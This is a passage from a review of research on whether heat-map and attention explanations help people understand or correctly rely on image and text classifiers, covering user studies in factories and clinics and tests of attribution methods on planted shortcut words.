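A reader may also want to know whether a particular answer is right. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested how well explanations help people judge this in 19 studies, each with 50 online participants. The studies hid the names of the classes so that participants had to judge by the explanation. Participants who saw a single Grad-CAM explanation believed 72.4% of the correct predictions from a network that identified bird species, and 67.2% of its wrong ones. For a network that classified everyday objects and animals, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%.

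In another task, participants saw Grad-CAM maps for four possible classes and chose the one they thought was correct. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. On bird images, participants were right 71.2% of the time when the network was right, but only 26.4% when it was wrong. When asked instead which class the network had chosen, they picked that class in 53.6% of the cases where the network was wrong. The maps gave participants some idea of what the network had answered, but almost no help in finding the right answer when it had made a mistake. The participants weren't bird experts, who might have noticed more.

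Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2% more accurate before they would prefer it for low-risk uses, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones.

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) may explain why people are so easily convinced. It proposes that people expect an AI to decide as they would, and that they interpret a heat map by comparing it with the explanation they would give. The theory matched participants' predictions in a preregistered experiment. If so, a map that highlights a bird's head would reassure most readers because they would look at the head too, even if the network had misidentified the features there.

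*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared heat maps with a simpler kind of explanation. In the study, 320 lay participants saw a picture with the network's label and confidence, and judged whether the label was correct. Some also saw a heat map from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the network's confidence. Others saw a map from separate software that marks the most conspicuous object in a picture. The last group saw three training pictures from the predicted class, chosen because the network represented them most similarly to the test picture.

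A third of the pictures were ordinary ones that the network had classified correctly, a third were ordinary ones it had misclassified, and a third contained tiny changes designed to fool it. Participants judged the following percentages correctly:

| Added to the label and confidence | Everyday pictures | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
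| Map of the most conspicuous object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1 | 57.2 |

Grad-CAM did about as well as a map that had nothing to do with the network being explained, so whatever participants gained from it on this task probably wasn't knowledge about the network. The similar pictures did significantly better than Grad-CAM on everyday subjects. In one example, the network labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet. Three pictures of real lorikeets showed that their plumage was different from the bee-eater's, which a highlight on the bird couldn't do.

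Seeing similar pictures hurt participants' performance on the dog breeds, because they often couldn't tell the breed in the examples from the breed in the picture they were judging. But when the researchers reweighted the results to match how often each kind of ordinary picture occurs in practice, similar pictures gave the best results for dogs as well. In a small follow-up on everyday subjects, six machine learning researchers who saw similar pictures averaged 76.7% and five who saw Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%, but these groups are too small to support a firm conclusion.

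### Do better metric scores mean better understanding?

Developers usually choose between attribution methods by computing a score, such as deletion, rather than by testing readers. Colin and colleagues compared their participants' results with deletion scores and found no clear relationship. The methods that helped people least with the wolves and leaves were among the best on deletion. The researchers suggest that focusing on faithfulness may even make explanations less useful. But deletion is only one imperfect measure of faithfulness, and six methods are too few to establish a trend.

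Nguyen and colleagues found that participants' accuracy had correlations of between −0.12 and 0.22 with three measures of how well a map overlaps an outline drawn by a person. Kim and colleagues also found almost no relationship between accuracy and such measures. These results concern plausibility and localisation more than faithfulness.

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) evaluated Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation using metrics and a study of 166 people with degrees in information or communication technology. For each of 12 classes, participants studied three pictures with heat maps, estimated the network's accuracy on that class, and predicted which of six more pictures it would classify correctly.

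Guided backpropagation came first on four of seven metrics, including deletion, where it scored 0.069 to Grad-CAM's 0.127 (lower is better). But people did best with Grad-CAM. Its users misjudged the network's accuracy by 18.1 percentage points on average, compared with 20.3 for guided backpropagation and 21.3 for LIME. They also had the lowest rate of wrong predictions, 37%, though the difference from guided backpropagation was not significant. Participants trusted the three methods equally and were equally satisfied with them.

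Guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the network, so its success on the metrics is a reason to doubt the metrics. But the differences between the groups of readers were small, and no group worked without maps, so the experiment can't show that any of the methods helped.

Within each group, Kares and colleagues also checked whether readers did better on the classes whose maps had better scores. With guided backpropagation and LIME, readers estimated accuracy better for classes with better deletion scores. With LIME, however, their estimates were worse for classes with better insertion scores. Because there were only 12 classes, these patterns may be due more to the particular classes than to the maps.

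All these experiments compared attribution methods whose maps differ in sharpness, clutter and detail as well as in faithfulness. Any of those differences could have affected the readers.

### Changing faithfulness and nothing else

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this problem by making their own maps. They drew wavy curves of 200 points and added a peak or a valley, 30 points wide, at a random position in each. A simulated AI assigned curves with an added peak to class A and those with an added valley to class B. The rest of each curve had ups and downs of a similar size, so a person couldn't tell by eye which one determined the class.

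A heat map over the curve marked the region the AI had used. For some participants, the researchers shifted this region sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the true one. The colours, smoothness and overall look of the maps stayed the same. Peaks and valleys were equally likely to occur anywhere, so the position of the highlight did not reveal the class and the team could leave the maps visible during the test.

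The 200 participants, recruited online, each saw maps of only one kind. They predicted the class of 20 curves and learned the AI's answer after each one, then predicted 20 more without feedback. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Afterwards, the participants described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Overlap with the true region | Participants | Average accuracy | Named the right pattern |
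|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Less faithful maps made people worse at predicting the AI. Accuracy with 70% or 55% overlap was significantly lower than with full overlap, and nobody in those two groups scored above 75%. Accuracy at 70% was already so low that it had little room to fall at 55%, and the team could rule out a further drop of 10 percentage points or more. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. The estimated loss was 6.6 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

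A shifted map may do so much damage because it cuts the pattern in half. At 55% overlap, the highlight covers mostly one slope of the peak or valley, plus some irrelevant curve beside it. A peak looks like a rise when the highlight is shifted left and like a fall when it is shifted right, and the reverse is true for a valley. The shifts went in both directions equally often, so a participant who tried to learn from the slope would find no connection between it and the class.

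A faithful map isn't always enough for understanding. Even with full overlap, only 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the answers, and many of the others stayed close to chance. Only 14 could name the pattern, although the rule was simple and participants had received feedback on 20 examples. Of the 23 successful participants, 12 named the right pattern, nine described something else and two reported no pattern. Some of them may have learned to use the map without being able to state the rule. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the highlighting, not the curve underneath.

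People were often poor judges of whether they had understood. With full overlap, their ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with the accuracy of their predictions (0.28 to 0.43). In the other groups, the correlations were mostly near zero. In the 55% group, whose predictions were barely better than guessing, 37% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

Several features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to a hospital. The AI was simulated and followed one simple rule that was always right. A network that relies on a shortcut is harder to understand, because a faithful map of it conflicts with what the reader knows about the task. The participants were lay people looking at abstract curves, whereas a radiologist can draw on knowledge of anatomy. That knowledge might compensate for a bad map or might make it more convincing. Real attribution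 methods may also scatter their errors over the picture instead of shifting one region.

Every group saw a map, so the study can't show whether the worst maps misled people or just failed to help them. No one knows where Grad-CAM or LIME would fall on the scale from 55% to 100%, either. But the experiment provides direct evidence that faithfulness itself affects understanding, which the comparisons of methods couldn't provide.

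### Where the network looked and what it found there

Baer and colleagues' fully faithful maps showed where the deciding feature was, but participants had to work out that its shape mattered. Readers have to take this step with every heat map. If a map highlights a dog's ear, the network may be responding to the ear's pointed tip, width or fur texture, and the highlight looks the same in each case.

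Colin and colleagues think this explains why the maps failed with the foxes. If the parts the network relies on look much the same in both species, a reader who knows where they are still can't predict its answer. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked in each task, using software designed to approximate human judgements of similarity. The more similar the regions were, the less the maps helped. But the comparison rests on only three tasks, and the maps may have failed with the foxes for another reason. The network separated wolves from huskies by a rule that people could state in a sentence, but its confusion of the two foxes may not follow any rule simple enough to learn from 15 pictures.

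Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, tried to supply the missing "what". Their method, also called CRAFT, starts with pictures that the network assigns to one class. It cuts them into smaller crops and records the network's internal activations for each crop in a table A. It then approximates the table as a product of two smaller ones with no negative entries:

A ≈ U × Wᵀ

Each column of W is a recurring pattern of activations, which the researchers call a concept, and U records how strongly each concept appears in each crop. To find out which concepts matter, CRAFT weakens them by random amounts and measures how much the network's output varies. For each concept, the user sees the crops in which it is strongest and a separate heat map.

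In one example, a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". An ordinary heat map showed which pixels were important but not why the network made the mistake. CRAFT linked the label to two concepts, which the researchers interpreted as dirt and ski pants. Both are common in pictures of shovels, ski pants because people often wear them to clear snow.

Fel and colleagues then tested CRAFT on Colin and colleagues' three tasks. For huskies and wolves, participants shown its explanations predicted 94% of the network's answers on average, compared with 82% for Grad-CAM. For the leaves, they predicted 86%, barely more than the 85% for the best heat maps. For the foxes, they predicted 52%, less than the 60% for people who saw no explanation.

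These results only partly support the idea that readers need to know what the network found. The extra information helped most with the wolves, where heat maps already worked, and didn't help with the foxes, the case the idea was meant to explain. CRAFT also leaves some guesswork, because it presents each concept as a group of image crops without a name. A reader who sees several crops of dirt may conclude that the network recognises soil when it actually responds to any rough brown surface, and would have to test it on other pictures to find out.

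## Decisions made with a heat map beside the AI's answer

A radiologist reading an X-ray is shown the network's answer and has to decide whether to accept it. Forward simulation instead tests whether people understand a network well enough to predict its answer. But a heat map could improve or worsen an operator's decisions regardless of how well the operator understands the network.

To measure the effect on decisions, researchers need to compare people who see the AI's answer and a heat map with people who see only the answer. A comparison with people working unaided isn't enough, because any improvement might come from the answer. The results also have to be split by whether the AI was right. For a yes-or-no question, a person's accuracy with AI help is

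accuracy = (1 − e) × A + e × R

Here e is the AI's error rate, A is the share of its correct answers that the person accepts, and R is the share of its wrong answers that the person rejects. Overreliance is 1 − R. Suppose the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and a heat map raises A from 0.8 to 0.9 but lowers R from 0.6 to 0.4. Accuracy rises from 0.78 to 0.85, so more patients get the right diagnosis. But the person now accepts 60% of the AI's mistakes instead of 40%, even though part of their role is to catch them.

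### Circuit boards and lung lesions

The strongest evidence for heat maps comes from two experiments by Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited people who do the tested tasks for a living.

The first experiment took place at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. The 48 workers in the final sample each inspected pictures of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective, and approved or rejected each board, for a total of 9,600 assessments. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of the places where the board differed from a faultless one.

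In the second experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained at least one, for a total of 5,650 assessments. They saw the same kind of score, with or without a heat map of the regions most relevant to it. The main measure in both experiments was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on faulty cases and the accuracy on clear ones. All figures in the table are percentages:

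| Measure | Workers, score only | Workers, score and map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6 | 96.3 | 79.1 | 83.8 |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0 | 93.0 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Correct AI answers accepted | 93.5 | 98.6 | 72.4 | 82.1 |
| Wrong AI answers overruled | 86.4 | 96.9 | 57.7 | 50.8 |

Heat maps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points among the factory workers and by 4.7 points among the radiologists. Both gains were statistically significant, and neither group worked more slowly with the maps. Of the factory workers who had maps, 73.1% outperformed the AI alone, which scored 95.6%. The maps also improved the performance of online workers with no factory experience by 6.3 points.

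With the heat map, the factory workers accepted more correct answers and overruled more wrong ones. They still missed about two of the 28 defects on average, and the published rates imply that the AI had flagged nearly all of these.

The radiologists' gain, by contrast, came entirely from fewer false alarms, since they found the same share of lesions with and without maps. With maps they saw lesions in about 23% of the clear X-rays, compared with 32% without. They also overruled fewer of the AI's wrong answers, so their overreliance rose from 42.3% to 49.2%. Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for that change. They attribute the gains to experts accepting more correct answers and overruling more wrong ones, but experts overruled more wrong answers only in the factory.

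The figures for the AI's wrong answers are based on very few pictures. Its accuracy on each task implies that it misjudged five of the 200 circuit boards and five of the 50 X-rays, with two missed faults and three false alarms in each set. Dozens of people judged those pictures, which is enough to show that the heat map made a difference for the five in the factory task, but a different five mistakes might have produced a different result.

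The radiologists were correct on about 71% of the X-rays without heat maps and 79% with them, while the AI alone was correct on 90%. The AI scored higher because it raised few false alarms, but it missed two of the seven lesions, while the average radiologist missed fewer than one. A missed lesion usually does more harm than an unnecessary scan.

### A biased model whose maps gave it away

Senoner and colleagues used AI systems that were right at least 90% of the time. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when the AI is systematically biased and its heat maps show that something is wrong.

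The study's 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They worked on two cases without AI, then six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly chose 226 of them to see heat maps alongside the predictions.

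Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, which are irrelevant to pneumonia.

Adding the reported changes to the baseline gives these accuracies, in percent:

| AI predictions | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
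|---|---|---|
| None (all participants) | 73.0 | – |
| Standard model | 75.9 | 77.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7 | 63.9 |

The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 15.5) when participants saw only its predictions, and by 9.1 points (4.9 to 13.2) when they also saw its maps. The 2.3-point difference in favour of the maps was not significant. Its confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps could have prevented more than half of the loss or slightly increased it, but they almost certainly did not prevent all of it. The standard model raised accuracy over the baseline by 2.9 points without maps (0.5 to 5.2) and 4.4 points with them (2.0 to 6.9). These ranges overlap so much that the larger gain with maps may be due to chance.

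This is a serious result for the safety case, because a faithful map that looks wrong should be the most useful kind. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the maps were meant to be obvious, showing the model "completely focused" on areas unrelated to the patient's condition. The team had expected participants to notice and stop relying on the predictions.

The participants may have failed to look at the map, to recognise that the highlight lay outside the lungs, or to conclude that the prediction was worthless. According to Malcom and Smith, Jabbour's account is that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A clinician who sees a highlighted bone cannot tell from it that the model is using the patient's age, and might assume that the network had found something subtle there. The participants were mainly people who treat patients, not specialists in reading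 images, so radiologists might have done better. The study was also a web survey, in which nobody's health depended on the answer.

A clinician who ignored the AI should have scored about 73%. The participants who saw the biased model's heat maps did much worse, so many of them must have kept relying on the model.

### Highlighted regions or similar cases

RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes an experiment that compared two kinds of explanation. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and other centres asked 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, to diagnose eight chest X-rays with the help of a simulated AI assistant. For one group, the assistant drew a box around the region that mattered most. For the other, it showed an X-ray from a past case with the same diagnosis. Each physician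 received six correct suggestions and two wrong ones, and could accept, modify or reject them. The percentages of correct diagnoses were:

| AI advice | Highlighted region | Similar past case |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8 | 85.3 |
| Incorrect | 23.6 | 26.1 |

Boxes clearly worked better when the advice was correct. They did slightly worse when it was wrong, but that difference was not statistically significant, and the experiment had much less data on wrong advice. Physicians with boxes also agreed with the assistant more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust", and one of them, Chien-Ming Huang, warned that it risks overreliance.

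The benefit of the boxes also depended on the reader's training and the assistant's stated confidence. When the advice was correct, radiologists did better with boxes than with similar cases only if the stated confidence was low, and the other physicians did so only if it was high. Physicians without radiology training may have deferred to advice that came with high confidence and a box, while radiologists may have needed the box only when they had a reason to doubt the advice.

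About three quarters of the diagnoses were wrong when the advice was wrong, but not all of these errors were due to overreliance. Some cases were difficult, and nobody diagnosed them without advice, so the number of errors physicians would have made anyway is unknown. Every physician also saw one of the two explanations, so the experiment can't show whether a box is better or worse than no explanation.

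Radiologists on the research team drew the boxes, so the correct ones were probably more precise than a real heat map. In the Stanford study of chest X-rays, even Grad-CAM matched radiologists' outlines much less closely than other radiologists did. The experiment therefore tested how readers respond to good highlights, which did not protect them from bad advice.

### When the explanation and the answer don't match

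A heat map can mark a real abnormality when the diagnosis is wrong, or an irrelevant area when the diagnosis is right. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) studied how these combinations affect people reading chest X-rays. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had training in reading these X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays in four blocks of 20. For each X-ray, the AI named one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants said whether it was present. One block had no explanation, one had a Grad-CAM heat map, one had a written explanation generated by a model trained on real radiology reports, and one had both the heat map and the text. The AI was right 70% of the time.

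Three radiologists rated how much clinically correct information each explanation contained, on a scale from 1 to 7. An explanation can score well on this scale without being faithful to the network. The researchers divided the explanations at the median rating and named the four combinations:

| | AI answer wrong | AI answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation rated lower | Revealing | Confusing |
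| Explanation rated higher | Misleading | Convincing |

In the misleading example, the AI wrongly suggested alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs of the lungs). The explanations received high ratings and led participants to agree with the AI. In the revealing example, poor explanations helped participants notice that the AI had wrongly diagnosed a collapsed area of lung.

Across all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions. Differences appeared when the researchers separated the cases by whether the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the answer. When the two did not match, accuracy was 4.9 points lower with heat maps and 3.9 points lower with heat maps and text together, though the second difference narrowly missed significance. When they did match, heat maps and text together were the most useful format, with accuracy 6.3 points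 higher than with no explanation, 4.5 higher than with heat maps alone and 7.1 higher than with text alone.

Written explanations caused the most overreliance. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw only text were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. Participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with a wrong answer when it came with a highly rated text than when it came with no explanation. They were less sensitive to the quality of text than to the quality of heat maps, so a poor text was less likely than a poor map to make them doubt a wrong answer. This helped them when the AI was right but the explanation was poor, because they accepted the answer anyway.

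On average, participants ranked text first, even though it misled them most, and heat maps last, slightly below no explanation. They also thought the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the researchers had made the AI's accuracy the same in every block. A hospital that chose an explanation format by surveying its doctors would probably choose text alone.

These results complicate developers' aim of making heat maps more clinically accurate, because an explanation protects readers only if its quality falls when the AI's answer is wrong. Better maps would help readers accept correct answers, but if wrong answers came with better maps too, readers would find them harder to catch.

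### The wider record

Müller's review of 68 experiments found more null effects than benefits. The results were worst for the operator's task, which is to judge the image itself. Benefits were rarer there than in tasks about understanding or checking the AI, and they appeared only when the AI's answer was correct.

Experts usually benefited no more from heat maps than lay people did. The maps generally did not help doctors classify medical images, and they did not help specialists find mines in sonar images. In one medical study, explanations helped doctors recognise a disease when the patient had it but also led them to diagnose it in healthy patients. Another study found that maps made people agree more with the AI's low-confidence predictions and less with its high-confidence ones.

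The quality of the map made little difference in several of the studies. When people estimated the ages of faces with AI help, for instance, they did about as well with distorted maps as with normal ones. Faithfulness did matter in Baer and colleagues' experiment, but there the map was almost the only source of information, whereas people can estimate a face's age by looking at it.

Müller's search ended in February 2024, before Senoner and colleagues began testing radiologists. Ud Din and colleagues searched until November 2025. Their 51 clinical studies cover several kinds of explanation, though 37 used attribution methods. The table shows the results of studies that measured each outcome explicitly:

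| Outcome | Studies | Benefit | Mixed | No effect | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only six studies explicitly tested safety, meaning whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong AI answers. Two found a benefit, but neither used ordinary heat maps. One presented similar past cases, and the other presented evidence for and against a diagnosis. Two found harm. In one, clinicians accepted the AI's answer in 86% of the cases where researchers had deliberately made it wrong, whichever explanation they saw. This shows heavy overreliance but not that the explanations caused it. The other gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of breast cancer predictions, including maps of the tumour's location, and they diagnosed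 less accurately with the more detailed explanations than with the simplest one.

The 23 favourable results for diagnostic decisions look better than they are, because the review accepted comparisons with clinicians who had no AI at all. One comes from a study in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and SmoothGrad heat maps. The heat maps contributed only 0.8 points of the 6-point gain, and that difference was not significant. When surgeons changed their minds because of the maps, 31% of the changes were wrong.

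Many of the other studies were small. The median number of clinicians was ten, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias. They conclude that attribution maps improve clinicians' opinion of an AI system but rarely improve their measured performance.

Very few studies tested explanations on patients as they came in. In one, a hospital put an AI with Grad-CAM maps into its emergency department to detect COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays. The AI was accurate, but the 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses. This result is disappointing for the system as a whole, but it is weak evidence about the maps, since physicians who ignore the AI's answer have no reason to study its map. In another study of patients, at three centres, doctors graded narrowed neck arteries more accurately with a real-time explainable system. Laboratory results may therefore hold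 in some clinics and not in others.

### What the reader can check

An earlier review by Fok and Weld, which Müller discusses, offers one reason for these conflicting results. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the AI's answer. If the AI reports a scratch on a circuit board and the map highlights where, an inspector can look at that spot and see whether the scratch is there. A map over a face doesn't allow this kind of check, because a user can't confirm from the highlighted wrinkles that a person is 46 and not 52.

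A highlight may influence readers even when they can't check it, because it makes the AI seem authoritative. It suggests that the AI has found something specific, and readers who see nothing there may assume that the AI sees more than they do. Müller reports that when an AI's map highlights an informative area, people tend to infer that the AI is correct.

Checking and deference should leave different traces in the data. A reader who checks the highlight should accept more of the AI's correct answers and reject more of its wrong ones. A reader who defers to it should accept more of both. The table shows how accuracy changed with a highlight, in percentage points:

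| Experiment | Compared with | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senoner and colleagues, factory | Score only | +5.1 | +10.5 |
| Senoner and colleagues, radiologists | Score only | +9.7 | −6.9 |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Prediction only | +1.5 (standard model) | +2.3 (biased model) |
| RSNA | Similar past case | +7.5 | −2.5 |

The factory task fits the verifiability argument very well. A missing component is visible, workers could compare each board with a picture of a faultless one, and the heat map showed them where to look. Even online workers with no knowledge of electronics could make that comparison, which would explain why they gained almost as much as the factory workers. The check also took only about five seconds per board.

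The radiologists' results look more like deference. Radiologists can check for a lung lesion in principle, but on an X-ray it may be small, faint and hard to tell from a blood vessel or a rib. But the maps mainly helped on clear X-rays, where a radiologist may instead have examined the highlighted spot, found nothing, and stopped worrying about the rest. Senoner and colleagues did not record where the radiologists looked, so their data can't distinguish between the two explanations. The drop when the AI was wrong also comes from only five X-rays.

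Jabbour and colleagues' biased model is a harder case. A highlighted bone doesn't help the reader check for pneumonia, so the argument is correct that the maps would not help much. But the reader could check whether the network had used the lungs, and that should have been enough to distrust it. Fok and Weld's condition concerns the AI's answer, and knowing that the answer has a bad basis doesn't tell a clinician what the patient has. The clinicians would have had to rely on their own judgement, and most apparently preferred a prediction with a bad basis to no prediction.

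The strongest evidence against the argument comes from cases where the reader could have checked the AI's advice but didn't benefit. The boxes in the Johns Hopkins experiment surrounded findings that a physician can look for, such as pneumonia, but they did not expose the wrong advice. Ud Din and colleagues discuss a mammography experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, in which heat maps did not reduce overreliance on wrong suggestions, even when the researchers added numerical details. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so an unfaithful attribution method did not cause this result. In an eye-tracking study, physicians looked at explanations no more when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

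Kayser and colleagues' results suggest that a heat map's usefulness also depends on whether finding an abnormality is enough to make the decision. In a misleading case, a doctor may look at the highlighted area, find a real abnormality and accept the diagnosis, even though the abnormality has another cause. Cloudy lung tissue, for example, could be pneumonia, fluid or blood, and the highlight looks the same for all three. The neurosurgeons had a similar problem, since they could presumably find the tumour without a map and needed to know its grade. On a circuit board, finding a difference from the faultless board is nearly enough, because any difference is a reason to reject the board.

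The argument therefore works better as a necessary condition than as a complete explanation. A highlight is likely to improve decisions if the hard part of the task is finding the right place, looking there settles the question, and the reader does look. The factory task in Senoner and colleagues' study met all three conditions, but few medical tasks do. Nobody has yet tested this directly by giving people the same AI and maps for tasks that differ only in how easily people can check the answer. Müller recommends roughly this kind of experiment, using tasks that look alike but make different demands on the reader.

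Older research on visual inspection supports the same account. According to Müller, marking the right part of an image has consistently helped people find targets such as faults. When the system marks the wrong place, people report targets that aren't there, and when it leaves a target unmarked, they tend to miss it. An inspector can rule out a false highlight by looking at it. But if the AI has overlooked a lesion, the map may show nothing there, and the radiologist has to search the whole X-ray unaided.

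## Highlighted words in language models

A program that labels a film review as positive or negative has a single output, so one heat map can explain it, much as with an X-ray. A language model that writes a passage is harder to explain.

One difficulty is that a score for each word can't show when a phrase matters only as a whole. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) describes film-review classifiers that learned to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10" and ignore most of the review. Neither "3" nor "10" reveals the verdict on its own.

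The length of the answer is another difficulty. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token has its own probability and therefore its own heat map, which covers the prompt and the answer up to that token. A prompt of 5,000 tokens and an answer of 200 produce just over a million scores. Nobody can read that many, so software has to combine them, and the method of combining them affects what the reader sees.

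### The dispute over attention

Many language networks seem to come with a heat map built in. Their attention layers give each word a weight α, with all the weights adding up to 1, and then average the network's internal representations h of the words:

average = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + α₃h₃ + …

Researchers often took a large attention weight on a word to mean that the word was responsible for the output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this mainly on LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text in order and carries information from word to word. They compared the attention weights with gradients and found an average rank correlation of 0.37 for film reviews and only about 0.1 for newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball.

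They then changed the weights and left the rest of the network unchanged. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste". Very different weights, which emphasised "was", gave the same output.

This can happen because an LSTM's representation of one word also contains information about the others. Suppose the representations of three words each contribute −3 to the verdict. Any weights that add up to 1 then give −3, so the weights don't show which word supplied the evidence. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65.

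In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new attention weights separately for each text, whereas a real network computes them with trained parameters. They therefore trained complete networks to copy the original network's predictions while attending to different words. On film reviews, one network had about the same F1 score as the original (0.905 against 0.902) but very different attention weights.

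They also passed the weights to a simple network that saw each word in isolation. Its F1 score on film reviews was 0.905 with the original attention weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with the copycat network's weights. The original weights therefore contained information about which words are useful for the task, but this does not show that the original network relied on those words.

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the weak correlations convincing, and their own copycat networks confirmed that different attention weights can produce the same predictions. They concluded that whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether the reader wants a plausible or a faithful explanation. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommended that developers who want faithful scores for words use attribution methods designed to produce them. The survey *Explainability for Large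 Language Models* (2023) expected the debate to continue.

### Planted words

Attribution methods also give conflicting results on text. In an example from Bastings and colleagues, the gradient gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in a sentence, LIME and gradient × input gave it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients gave it a middling score.

To find out which methods reveal shortcuts, the team added made-up words to film reviews, short sentences and Wikipedia comments. They planted three kinds of shortcut:

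- **Single word:** one made-up word determines the label.
- **Word in context:** the word determines the label only if another made-up word is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** the label depends on which of two made-up words comes first.

They then checked that the networks had learned the shortcuts. On texts whose labels depended only on the planted words, these networks were right at least 99.7% of the time, while networks trained on the original data were right 50% of the time. This check largely addresses the usual problem with artificial data, which is that a network may be accurate without using the intended feature. However, it doesn't prove that both words in a two-word shortcut influenced the network equally.

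The score for a method is its precision, the share of the planted words that it ranks at the top. These are the results for the longer film reviews, where BERT is an early transformer, the design behind current language models:

| Network and method | Single word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LSTM, gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
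| LSTM, Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| BERT, gradient | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT, gradient × input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| BERT, Integrated Gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

For BERT, the plain gradient tied with two other methods on the single-word shortcut and was clearly the best on both two-word shortcuts. For the LSTM, it found the single word perfectly but only about half of the planted words in the two-word tests. In the Wikipedia comments, a reader using the LSTM's gradient scores would have had to read down to the 26th-ranked word on average to find both words of the context shortcut, compared with the second for BERT.

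Small details of a method also mattered. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is a list too, and the software has to reduce it to one score. If the list is (3, −3), its average is 0, but its geometric length is √(9 + 9), or about 4.2. The gradient results above use the length. When Bastings and colleagues used the average instead, BERT's precision on the ordered pair fell from 0.96 to 0.41.

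The figures come from a single training run of each network, and both networks are small by current standards. The results support the team's advice to test methods on the network and kind of shortcut in question, but to do this a developer must already have some idea of what the shortcut might look like.

### Answers that run to several sentences

LRP, which passes relevance backwards through a network, needs changes before it works on transformers. Attention weights come from softmax, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1, and there is no simple way to divide relevance through softmax. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) reports that naive adaptations of LRP produce unstable maps and fail to keep the total relevance constant.

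One remedy is to treat the attention weights as fixed numbers and pass relevance back only through the representations they multiply. The resulting map doesn't reflect how the network computed the weights. If the word "not" affects an answer only by shifting attention between other words, it can get a score of 0 even though deleting it would change the answer.

A developer can also reduce the number of scores by dividing the prompt into passages. Occlusion extends naturally to this case:

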